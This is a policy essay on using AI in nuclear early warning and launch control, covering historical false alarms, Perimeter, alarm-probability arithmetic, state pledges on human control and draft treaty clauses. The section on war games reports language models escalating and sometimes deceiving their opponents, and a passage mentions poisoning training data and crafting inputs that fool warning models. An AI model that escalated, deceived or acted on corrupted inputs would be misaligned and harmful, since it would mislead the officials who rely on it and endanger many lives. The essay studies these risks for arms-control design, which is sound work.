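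**China.** For decades China planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating, so it needed little warning. It has since built infrared satellites and large radars, and Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping with a warning system. The Pentagon estimated in late 2025 that Chinese satellites could detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds, and that an alert could reach a command center in three or four minutes. Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) described a "policy shift" toward launch on warning. These are American assessments, and Beijing has not published its procedures. Saltini and colleagues observe that China has little Cold War equipment to work around and can therefore adopt new technology quickly. This gives China an opportunity to use AI in warning but doesn't show that it has done so.

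### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from an exercise scenario had entered the live warning computers. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, learned that the sensors had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes.

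Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed submarine-launched missiles on their way. The numbers changed erratically, and displays at different command posts disagreed. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip was replacing some of the zeros with 2s. As before, officers established from the sensor stations that there was no attack, but bomber crews had already started their engines. The fault recurred three days later.

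On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Oko satellite system falsely reported one American missile and then four more, apparently because sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like rocket exhaust from the satellite's angle. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) recounts that he thought five missiles was too few for a real first strike and knew that the ground radars had seen nothing. The radar evidence was weak in the first few minutes, when the radars could not yet have detected a missile from the United States. His judgment about the number mattered more, and no rule required him to make it.

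In the fourth case, the radar detected a real rocket. Norwegian and American scientists launched it from northern Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the aurora, and to Russian radar operators it resembled a missile from a submarine. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though some specialists doubt that the alarm went as far as he implied. The radars kept tracking the rocket, and within minutes its path showed that it was heading away from Russia.

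In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked properly, and the error entered in the computers and communications links behind them. A second sensor protects against that kind of fault only if somebody can consult it directly. American procedure provided for this. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a routine in which NORAD's director contacted sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened a "missile display conference". Software that merged all the sensor data and showed officers only the result would remove that check.

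The famous cases were a tiny share of the events that crews had to judge. Hayes reproduces figures from a 1985 naval thesis showing that routine conferences more than doubled between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, while conferences to evaluate possible threats rose fourfold. Only six led to the next level, a threat assessment conference. Governments publish no comparable figures today, so public evidence cannot show whether newer software has made false alarms rarer.

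### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", is a Soviet system from the 1980s built to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the country's leaders. War on the Rocks gives the usual account of how it works. Someone first has to activate the system, presumably in a crisis. A network of sensors then checks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet, now Russian, territory. If the sensors detect them, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If no signal comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty.

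Former Soviet officers have added that the officer would sit in a deep bunker and could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast orders to the surviving missiles. The United States also had a missile-borne transmitter for launch orders, as Cortino and Murphy mention, although it did not use sensors to decide who held launch authority.

On this account, Perimeter would not carry out an AI-only launch, because people activate it and a person gives the final order. But the account rests mostly on interviews with people who worked on the Soviet version, and Russia has never published the design. Senior Russian officials called Perimeter combat ready in 2011 and spoke of improvements to it in 2018. They did not say whether the improvements changed the officer's role, so nobody outside the Russian government can rule that out.

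The argument for Perimeter is that a leader who knows retaliation is certain has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The system also reportedly reacts to explosions, which are harder to misidentify than a flash on an infrared sensor. But if the sensors registered an accident or a terrorist bomb as an attack while communications were down, the officer would have to decide whether to launch with almost no information beyond what the machine supplied. The treaty's rules on launch should address whether such a decision counts as real human control.

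### What an alarm is worth

An alarm from a very accurate system can still be wrong most of the time, because nuclear attacks are so rare. A worked example shows why. **The inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real system.** Suppose that:

- the probability of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million
- a sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years
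- the sensor detects 99% of real attacks

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm means an attack. It divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm:

P(attack | alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the daily probability of attack, d is the detection rate and f is the daily probability of a false alarm. With one sensor, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.00000099 / (0.00000099 + 0.0001), or about 1%, so about 99 alarms in 100 would be false.

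Now suppose officers act only when two sensors raise the alarm together. If the sensors err independently, the chance that both give a false alarm on the same day is one in 10,000 times one in 10,000, or one in 100 million. Both detect a real attack 98% of the time.

| System | True alarms per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 100 | About 1% |
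| Two independent sensors | 0.98 | 0.01 | About 99% |
| Two sensors with shared AI software | 0.98 | 10 | About 9% |

In the last row, the same AI software interprets the data from both sensors, so some inputs cause false alarms from both at once. In the example, this happens on one day in 100,000. Each sensor is as accurate as before, and nine out of ten of its false alarms still occur alone, but the joint false alarms reduce the chance that a double alarm is real from near certainty to about one in 11.

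Better software might not fix this. Suppose that AI cut each sensor's false alarms by a factor of ten, to one day in 100,000, but a tenth of the remaining ones still hit both sensors at once. A double alarm would then mean an attack about half the time. Two mediocre sensors that fail independently would be much more trustworthy than two excellent ones that share a weakness. For a double alarm from the original sensors to mean an attack 90% of the time, they could share no more than about one false alarm in 1,000.

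The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. In a severe crisis, a leader might put the daily chance of attack at one in 1,000, and then even a single sensor's alarm would imply about a 91% chance that an attack was under way. Petrov's sense of the wider situation was therefore relevant evidence. A false alarm during a crisis is so dangerous because a leader who already expects an attack has good statistical reasons to believe the alarm.

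### Whether AI would improve warning

Blair's timeline suggests that faster analysis by AI would give leaders little extra time, though advocates of AI in warning usually begin with this benefit, as Higgins does in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (2025). Satellites already transmit their data instantly, and software cannot extend a radar's range past the horizon. AI might shorten the three minutes of first assessment, but much of the next six is spent reaching and briefing the president and advisers.

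Leaders may not use the extra time to think, either. According to the National Security Archive, American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice of an attack; when satellites lengthened this in the early 1970s, launch on warning became more practical. Participants in the scientists' workshop worried that AI could likewise speed up decisions. They also pointed out other ways to gain time, some of which may carry less risk. For example, a president prepared to rely on submarines for retaliation would not have to decide before the first warheads landed.

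The argument from volume and variety is stronger. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missile launches detected in a quiet shift at the Colorado base that runs the American warning satellites, compared with hundreds in a day during recent wars. Machine learning is good at sorting large numbers of similar events, and it might separate warheads from decoys better than hand-written rules do. It might also help with weapons the existing system handles badly. Hypersonic gliders maneuver in flight, which makes their targets hard to predict, and Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines would probably escape detection. Missing an attack is also an error, and Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a stealthy strike pushes states toward more automation.

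Correll said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them. This is probably the most useful application, because it could give leaders hours or days of notice, with time for people to check the result.

The best-known objection to automating early warning is that nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so a model has no real examples to learn from. Missile launches themselves are common, and engineers can train software to recognize one using data from decades of tests, space missions and wars. But they have no real attacks on which to train it to judge whether 40 simultaneous launches are an attack, an exercise or a computer fault. They would have to use simulations, and a model trained on simulations learns its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave. Petrov assumed that a first strike would be large, which happened to lead him to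 the right answer, but a model that had learned the same rule might classify a real attack that began with five missiles as a false alarm.

A neural network's opacity makes its errors harder to catch. Engineers could trace the 1980 fault to a single chip, but a mistake in a neural network may have no such location. An officer with three minutes to report cannot investigate why the model is 97% confident. Su and colleagues quote Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai researcher, who warned that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled nuclear control systems would raise doubts about those systems' decisions in an emergency.

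Opacity also makes models more vulnerable to attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that an adversary could corrupt training data or craft signals that a model misreads. Even without an attack, officers may trust a machine too readily.

The most serious risk, as in the Bayesian example, is an error that affects several sensors at once. War on the Rocks and Higgins both suggest running several algorithms trained on different data. That would help, but the algorithms are hard to make truly independent when real data are scarce, because two contractors may use the same simulator or adapt the same underlying model. Researchers have also found that inputs designed to fool one image-recognition model often fool others that were trained separately. It is safer to keep at least one path from sensor to officer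 free of machine learning, so that a person can check what the radar itself detected.

Errors may also come from outside the nuclear system. Shanahan warns that small mistakes in ordinary intelligence software could add up to a false picture without leaders knowing that AI had shaped it. The satellites that watch for nuclear attack also serve regional commanders, who need to warn troops about short-range missiles within seconds. According to Hayes, those commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. In peacetime an operator must take two actions to release a regional warning, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. A model tuned for regional warning would therefore be a poor choice for strategic warning, even though both use the same satellite data.

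The workshop report lists early warning among the "low-stakes" uses of AI. That label is defensible for a program that cleans up a radar signal, but not for one used to tell a president how likely it is that the country is under attack.

### Functions a treaty could name

A successor treaty could define automated early warning as a set of separate functions and attach different obligations to each:

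1. **Detection:** deciding that a sensor reading is a launch or a nuclear explosion.
2. **Tracking:** calculating an object's path, likely impact point and time of arrival.
3. **Fusion:** combining reports from different sensors into one picture.
4. **Attack assessment:** stating how likely it is that the country is under nuclear attack.
5. **Notification:** sending an alarm to commanders or leaders.
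6. **Decision support:** proposing or ranking responses.
7. **Transfer of authority:** allowing someone outside the normal chain of command to order a launch, as Perimeter reportedly does.
8. **Execution:** composing, sending or carrying out a launch order.

Governments will not give up automated detection or tracking, because people cannot do either fast enough. Fusion needs more care because it can hide disagreement between sensors. Machine learning is hardest to justify in attack assessment, where real data are missing and errors matter most. The last two functions concern control of the weapons more than warning, but a treaty that left them out would not cover a system that connected an alarm directly to a launch.

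The treaty should define each function by what the software reports, not by how engineers have divided the code. In an example from War on the Rocks, a program that has learned to recognize a missile being fueled could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". The first is detection and the second is an assessment of intent, although the model and the image may be identical. Existing systems mostly perform these functions in separate programs, but a single neural network could take in raw satellite and radar data and produce only a probability of attack. That would combine the first four functions and leave an officer no intermediate result to check.

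## What a duty of human control over nuclear launch would require

A president could still make the final decision even if one neural network did everything from detection to attack assessment. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but their statements cover different parts of the process from detection to launch, and none is binding under international law. A successor treaty would need a duty that the United States, Russia and China all understand in the same way.

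Human control here means that a person makes a specified decision and can actually refuse. An AI-only launch is a use of nuclear weapons that a machine orders or carries out without a human decision at the time.

### What governments have promised

In January 2021 a commission advising the US government on AI recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects later government statements. The table gives the main ones; the Russian wording is an unofficial translation.

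| Who and when | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Political control, however the armed forces use AI |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Advice before the decision and launch after it |
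| United States and China, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, defense act for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out an order |
| China, November 2025 | human beings take "the ultimate responsibility" | Weapons systems in general |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
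| Russia, 2026 | human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons in general |
| United States, May 2026 | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Advice and launch |

Pakistan has said it supports the principle and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. The association lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea.

The joint Western formula of 2022 is the most demanding because it includes the word "informing". A government that took it literally could not rely on software alone to inform a president that an attack was under way. The November 2024 statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping omits that word. It was still a diplomatic gain because China partly matched the Western pledge. Earlier that year, a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly urged China and Russia to match it, The News reported. Russia's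 2026 wording appeared in a national report, not a joint commitment.

The American pledge has survived a change of president, but its wording has changed slightly. Biden's 2022 nuclear policy review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's version applies "in all cases" but no longer mentions all critical actions, so one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it. The new wording may only be tidier drafting. The act of Congress is a statement of policy, and a later Congress can change it.

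The newest commitment is the vaguest. On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred term for AI. He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Reuters report of the interview, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons.

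The understanding presumably covers a nuclear launch, which is surely a major military action. It is also broader than the 2024 statement because it extends to conventional war. But a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and Bessent did not say what counts as major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. A negotiator could cite the understanding as evidence of political will but could not copy its wording into a treaty.

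### The vote at the United Nations

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution on human control that Mexico proposed at the UN General Assembly in late 2025. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over NC3 until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that AI systems in NC3 "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other states how they apply these policies, as far as national security allows.

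The General Assembly's First Committee, which debates disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the eight opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The full Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS.

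The Western states' reasons are surprising, given that the preamble quotes their own pledge. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also for Britain and the United States, said the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The three governments then repeated their pledge to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves, RSIS reports, and China's reasoning was similar to that of the others. Pakistan objected that the resolution covered only NC3 and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and what they disclose about them.

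The United States probably voted against the resolution more because of concerns about who writes the rules for AI than because of human control over nuclear launch. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that it also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. It objected to what it called a step towards a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. A treaty negotiated among a few nuclear powers would avoid both this objection and Russia's.

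Some supporters worried instead that rules for controlling nuclear weapons might imply that the weapons are acceptable. Zimbabwe (2025) said its vote in favor did not give permission to use them or threaten to use them.

The resolution also put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. On 4 December 2026 the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal, which mentioned early warning as well as command and control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

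### The argument for a binding ban

Rodgers and Horschig (2026), in *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world*, think a ban on AI-only launch "should be an easy win for arms control". The case for putting one in a treaty has four premises:

1. No state gains from letting a machine start a nuclear war.
2. The main nuclear powers have already promised not to do it.
3. Writing the promise into a treaty would therefore cost them little.
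4. A binding promise would reassure the other parties.

Rodgers and Horschig advise governments to issue international statements and domestic policy guidance, and their immediate advice does not include a treaty. Each premise must withstand harder questions if it is to support a treaty.

**Automatic retaliation.** Some strategists think a state could deter a surprise attack on its leaders by giving a machine authority to launch. Such an attack makes sense only if the attacker expects it to prevent retaliation, and it would not if a machine were certain to retaliate. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a related case in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, a 2019 article in War on the Rocks. They feared that fast and stealthy missiles would leave a president no time to decide, and proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance.

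North Korea has gone further in public with a 2022 law that provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command and control system. The law does not specify whether an officer or a machine would launch the strike.

The argument depends on how many deliberate attacks the machine would prevent and how many accidental wars it would start. Let a be the yearly probability of a deliberate attack without the machine, r the share of those attacks that it would deter, and f the extra yearly probability of a launch by mistake. If both kinds of war are equally bad, the machine makes war less likely only if:

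a × r > f

As an illustration, if a well-armed state faces a one in 1,000 chance of attack each year and automatic retaliation would deter a tenth of those attacks, the machine would have to launch by mistake less than once in 10,000 years to prevent more attacks than it starts. No test program could establish that, and NORAD's computers showed two false attacks within seven months in 1979 and 1980. For a small state that faces a one in 50 chance of attack each year and could deter half of the attacks, the limit would be one mistaken launch in 100 years, which its leaders might believe they could meet.

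The first premise is therefore fairly secure for the United States, Russia and China, which have submarines and mobile missiles that could survive an attack. It is weaker for North Korea, which would not be a party. Large powers can also get most of the benefit of automated launch by delegating to people. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, and a commander still has to act on them. Secrecy further weakens the case for automation, because a machine cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. The Soviet Union built Perimeter without announcing it.

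**What "control" means.** The second premise is true only of some meanings of the word. A leader could claim to control a launch in any of these senses:

- The leader sets the conditions for launch and switches on a machine that later carries them out.
- A person approves the launch when it happens.
- A person approves it after seeing information that the machine did not supply, and could have refused.

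Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system would satisfy the first meaning because the president would have made the decisions beforehand. Biden and Xi's wording does not clearly exclude such a system. China's phrase about ultimate responsibility could also describe a commander who answers for what a machine did alone.

The term "in the loop" is somewhat stricter. The Arms Control Association traces it to a 2012 Pentagon definition that requires an operator to select specific targets and authorize the attack. A person who can only interrupt an automatic process is "on the loop". Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control", or terms such as "context-appropriate human control and judgement", into international agreements because international law does not define them. Russia has a point, and the remedy is to specify what act a person must perform and when. Adding "at the time of use" to the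 ban would exclude advance approval without requiring agreement on what "meaningful" means.

**The drawbacks of a binding text.** In the New York votes, three governments opposed a nonbinding text that largely matched their own policy, which is evidence against the third premise. They would have more reason to oppose a treaty. Once "human control" had a legal definition, other parties could ask how a particular program complied, and the answer might reveal how the warning system works or where an enemy could disrupt it. Lawyers might also read a loose definition as forbidding useful software, such as a program that filters out false launch alerts.

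Rodgers and Horschig are right that the ban would mostly "codify and reinforce existing practice". States would therefore give up little by accepting it, but its benefit today would also be limited. The ban would be more useful later if faster missiles or better software made a future leader want to automate the launch decision.

**Reassurance.** Rodgers and Horschig also report Russia's objection that nobody can verify such a pledge. An unverifiable pledge may still be believable if the government making it has its own reasons to keep it. Leaders in peacetime have such reasons, because handing the decision to a machine means giving up power over the most important order they could give.

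Those reasons weaken in a crisis, when a leader who expects to die in a first strike may want retaliation to be automatic. If the military has already built an automatic launch system, the leader can switch it on within minutes. A ban on use alone would therefore fail when other parties most needed reassurance, so the ban should also cover developing, testing and installing such a system.

### What the human is shown

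Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He worries that software may determine what a leader sees, give commanders lists of responses that omit creative solutions, and present wrong conclusions with confidence. A ban on AI-only launch would not prohibit a president from ordering a launch because a model had mistaken an exercise for an attack.

This objection is correct, and some arithmetic shows how large the gap could be. Suppose a program wrongly reports an attack about once in 27 years, like the single sensor in the earlier example, and an officer must approve each report before it goes to the president. If the officer catches nine false reports in ten, one reaches the president about once in 274 years. If the officer catches only one in ten, one reaches the president about once in 30 years, which is hardly better than having no officer, even though both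 arrangements keep a human in the loop. The numbers are invented, but the officer's value depends almost entirely on how often he or she rejects the program's false reports.

Researchers call excessive trust in a machine's output **automation bias**. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment that tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion attributed to a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The researchers varied how competent the source was said to be and measured how often participants switched.

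People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among people who knew the most. Participants' responses also depended on the difficulty of the task, their own confidence and the description of the adviser as highly competent. An hour of instruction on a new warning tool might therefore be worse than none if it leaves officers confident in a system they do not understand.

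The participants were members of the public taking a survey, with nothing at stake and no training in air defense. A duty officer at NORAD has practiced for years, knows that alarms are usually false, and can telephone a radar station. The experiment is good evidence that the bias exists and varies with knowledge, but it cannot be used to estimate how often nuclear crews would show it.

Trained crews can also trust automation too much. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after its computer classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, killing both airmen. Days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory board later criticized the system's largely automatic operation and the training of crews to trust its software. The Patriot crews had only moments to decide, as a nuclear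 warning crew would.

Too little trust in the software is also dangerous. An officer who always dismissed its warnings might miss a real attack, and a government that expected this would be tempted to remove the officer from the launch process. The aim should be to give people some independent way to tell when the software is wrong.

### War games played by language models

Other studies examine the advice a machine might give. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera et al., 2024) had language models govern eight fictional countries. Each simulation ran for 14 turns, and on every turn the models chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a neutral setting, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. All five escalated at times, in patterns that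 were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

Those models are now several generations old, and the one that behaved worst was a base version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. A skeptic could reasonably have expected better models to escalate less.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported a less comforting result in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from its announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

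At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or surrender, though some reduced the level of violence. The models reasoned well about their opponents and sometimes deceived them, so confusion alone does not explain their escalation. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. That finding is the most relevant to early warning, because the adviser and the president would both face a deadline of minutes.

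The 95% comes from a contest in which the models played fictional leaders and had nuclear options on the menu every turn, so it is not the chance that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. Twenty-one games is a small sample, newer models have since replaced all three, and a different prompt might produce different behavior.

People also escalate in war games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis with those of simulated teams run by language models. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions and strategies. If a model's advice usually resembled an expert's, the people relying on it would find it hard to notice when it didn't.

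None of these studies tested an experienced officer working under time pressure with a model that was sometimes wrong about a nuclear attack. That experiment would inform treaty design much more than further games between models, and the United States, Russia and China could each run it without revealing anything about their real systems.

### Four possible clauses

A successor treaty could contain any or all of the following obligations. The wording is a sketch.

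1. **Bare ban.** No party will develop, test, install or use a system that can order or execute nuclear use without a human decision at the time of use.
2. **Minimum human role.** People will perform specified acts when a party assesses an attack, advises its leader and carries out a launch order.
3. **Firebreaks.** No automated output will by itself raise the readiness of nuclear forces, assign them targets or transfer authority to launch.
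4. **Reporting.** Each party will regularly tell the others where it uses machine learning in NC3 and which acts it reserves for people.

The bare ban would add legal force and close the loophole of advance approval. It would outlaw a fully automatic version of Perimeter but not the version that former Soviet officers describe. It is short enough for leaders to agree on without years of technical work, but it would not stop a misled president from ordering a launch.

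A minimum human role addresses that problem. During attack assessment, an officer could look at data from at least one sensor that no machine-learning model had processed, and record a judgment before seeing the model's estimate. Participants in the Horowitz and Kahn experiment also gave their own judgment before seeing advice, which showed when the advice had changed someone's mind. Whoever advises the leader would have to say which conclusions came from software and present waiting as an option. Launching would require two people to act separately.

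These steps take time, and in Blair's timeline crews have only about three minutes for the first assessment. Recording a judgment might take ten seconds, but reading an unfamiliar raw display could take much longer unless crews practiced it constantly. The clause must also not require a veto for everyone in the chain. American launch crews check whether an order is authentic, not whether it is wise, and no president would ratify a treaty that changed this. The ability to refuse must belong to whoever makes the decision, which in a system like Perimeter may be the officer in the bunker.

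Firebreaks deal with escalation before anyone considers a launch. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated barriers inside command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Suppose one country's software detects mobile missiles leaving their garrisons and automatically puts bombers on alert. The other country's software detects the bombers and disperses more missiles, and the first country's software responds again. Each action falls short of nuclear use, so a ban covering only launch would not apply. A firebreak would hold the first alert until an officer approved it, preferably through a switch the software could not operate.

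Stock exchanges use a kind of firebreak when they halt trading after a sudden fall. But an exchange can stop all traders at once, while a military that paused alone would fear that its enemy had not. A firebreak that could block retaliation would also be an attractive target for hackers. Firebreaks would therefore be safer on increases in readiness than on a verified order from the president. The treaty should also let software stop an automated process without waiting for permission. Biden's 2022 wording would need careful adaptation because it required a human in the loop to terminate nuclear use as well as to initiate it, which could conflict with such automatic stops.

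A reporting requirement would restrain governments the least but might be the easiest to start. Kimball would require military officials to report regularly on AI tools in nuclear operations and on what they have done to reduce the risks, with independent audits. The UN resolution asked for something similar on a voluntary basis. Governments would refuse foreign auditors access to NC3, so the first audits would have to be national, with each government sharing its general findings.

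A government could lie in its report or use vague language. Specific questions would make both harder, because an official would have to sign a definite answer that later evidence could contradict. For Russia, one useful question would be whether the duty officer in Perimeter is free to decide against launching.

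## How earlier treaties counted weapons and checked the count

An official is less likely to sign a false report if the other side can check it. Under New START, each country declared its weapons in detail and gave the other several ways to check the declaration. Much of that system would work for large uncrewed aircraft and ships, but it was not designed to show what a weapon's computer does.

### New START's checks, step by step

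The negotiators first had to agree on vocabulary. The treaty's protocol defines 90 terms, which the US government explained to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. A "warhead", for example, is a unit for counting. Each reentry vehicle on a missile (the cone that carries a weapon back through the atmosphere) counts as one warhead, even if it holds a conventional weapon. Each bomber also counts as one warhead, though it can carry many more, because neither country routinely keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers and a count of the weapons on board would have been zero.

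The definition of "aircraft" would cause problems in a treaty on autonomy because it covers only a "manned machine". A bomber has to be an airplane, and an airplane has to be an aircraft, so an intercontinental nuclear bomber built to fly without a crew would not have counted as a bomber.

The rest of the system is easiest to follow through a single weapon. Suppose Russia built a Yars, a solid-fueled intercontinental missile that travels on a truck:

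1. Russia notified the United States 48 hours before the missile left the factory, so that American satellites could watch for it.
2. The missile carried a unique identifier, a serial number that Russia could not use twice.
3. When crews loaded the missile onto its launcher, it became "deployed" and counted toward the limit of 700. Russia had five days to report the change.
4. Every six months Russia sent updated data on its whole force, including the number of warheads on deployed missiles at each base.
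5. American inspectors could visit the base, read the identifier and count the reentry vehicles.
6. When Russia scrapped the missile, it followed an agreed procedure and reported that too.

Serial numbers made cheating riskier because a single missile would be evidence of a violation if its number was missing from the database or appeared on another missile. Without serial numbers, inspectors who found one missile too many at a base could not rule out that it had just arrived from somewhere else.

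Under New START, each country could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases for deployed missiles, submarines and bombers. Eight were "Type Two" inspections, at places such as storage depots that held only non-deployed weapons, or at former sites to confirm that no weapons had returned. START I had allowed 28 inspections a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the lower number, arguing that one Type One inspection covered what had taken two under START I, and that inspectors had 35 sites to cover instead of 70.

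In a warhead count under New START, the hosts told the inspectors how many reentry vehicles were on each deployed missile at the base, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check (State Department, *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, 2025). The hosts therefore had to declare their counts before they knew which missile the inspectors would pick. They could cover the reentry vehicles to hide design details, so inspectors counted the bumps under the cover (Morić and Korda, *Inspections without Inspectors*, Federation of American Scientists, 2025). If the hosts said that an object was not nuclear, inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

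Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but it can deter large-scale cheating. Suppose that one deployed missile in ten carries more warheads than its owner declares. If inspectors pick at random, the chance that they find at least one such missile in n inspections is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

That gives about 65% after one year and 96% after three. If only one missile in 100 carries extra warheads, the chance in the first year drops to about 10%, but a force of 500 missiles would then have only five such missiles, too few to change the military balance. The real odds were somewhat lower, because inspectors used some of their ten visits on bomber bases.

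New START also drew on evidence from outside the bases. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its weapons from them, although it could keep using shelters at missile bases. The two sides could also exchange telemetry, the data a missile broadcasts during a test flight, from up to five launches each per year. Either side could raise concerns in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

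By the spring of 2021 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The inspections all took place before April 2020 and amounted to almost exactly the full quota for both sides. They continued through Russia's annexation of Crimea and the collapse of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

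The commission was less successful at settling disputes. In 2018 Russia complained about how the United States had converted some Trident submarine launchers and B-52H bombers so that they would no longer count toward the treaty's limits, the Arms Control Association reported. Although inspectors could look at the converted hardware, Russia said it could not confirm that the launchers could no longer fire missiles or that the bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. It was still complaining when the commission stopped meeting.

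### The type rule

The hardest counting problem of the 1970s was how to count the warheads on missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to separate targets. Satellites could not show how many warheads were inside a silo, and neither superpower yet allowed the other's inspectors onto its missile bases.

SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), solved the problem by counting missiles by type. Once a country had flight-tested a type with two or more independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the country had also flown it with only one. The same rule applied to launchers. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Soviet Ukraine, silos for single-warhead missiles stood near similar-looking silos for MIRVed ones, so the treaty counted every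 launcher in both areas as MIRVed. This was a real concession, because SALT II allowed each side only 820 launchers for MIRVed land-based missiles. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both countries observed it until 1986.

Neither side could see how many warheads the other's deployed missiles carried, so the type rule relied on flight tests instead. This worked because no military would depend on a multiple-warhead missile that it had never flown. It could not hide the flight, because radars and ships near the test range could track the warheads as they separated.

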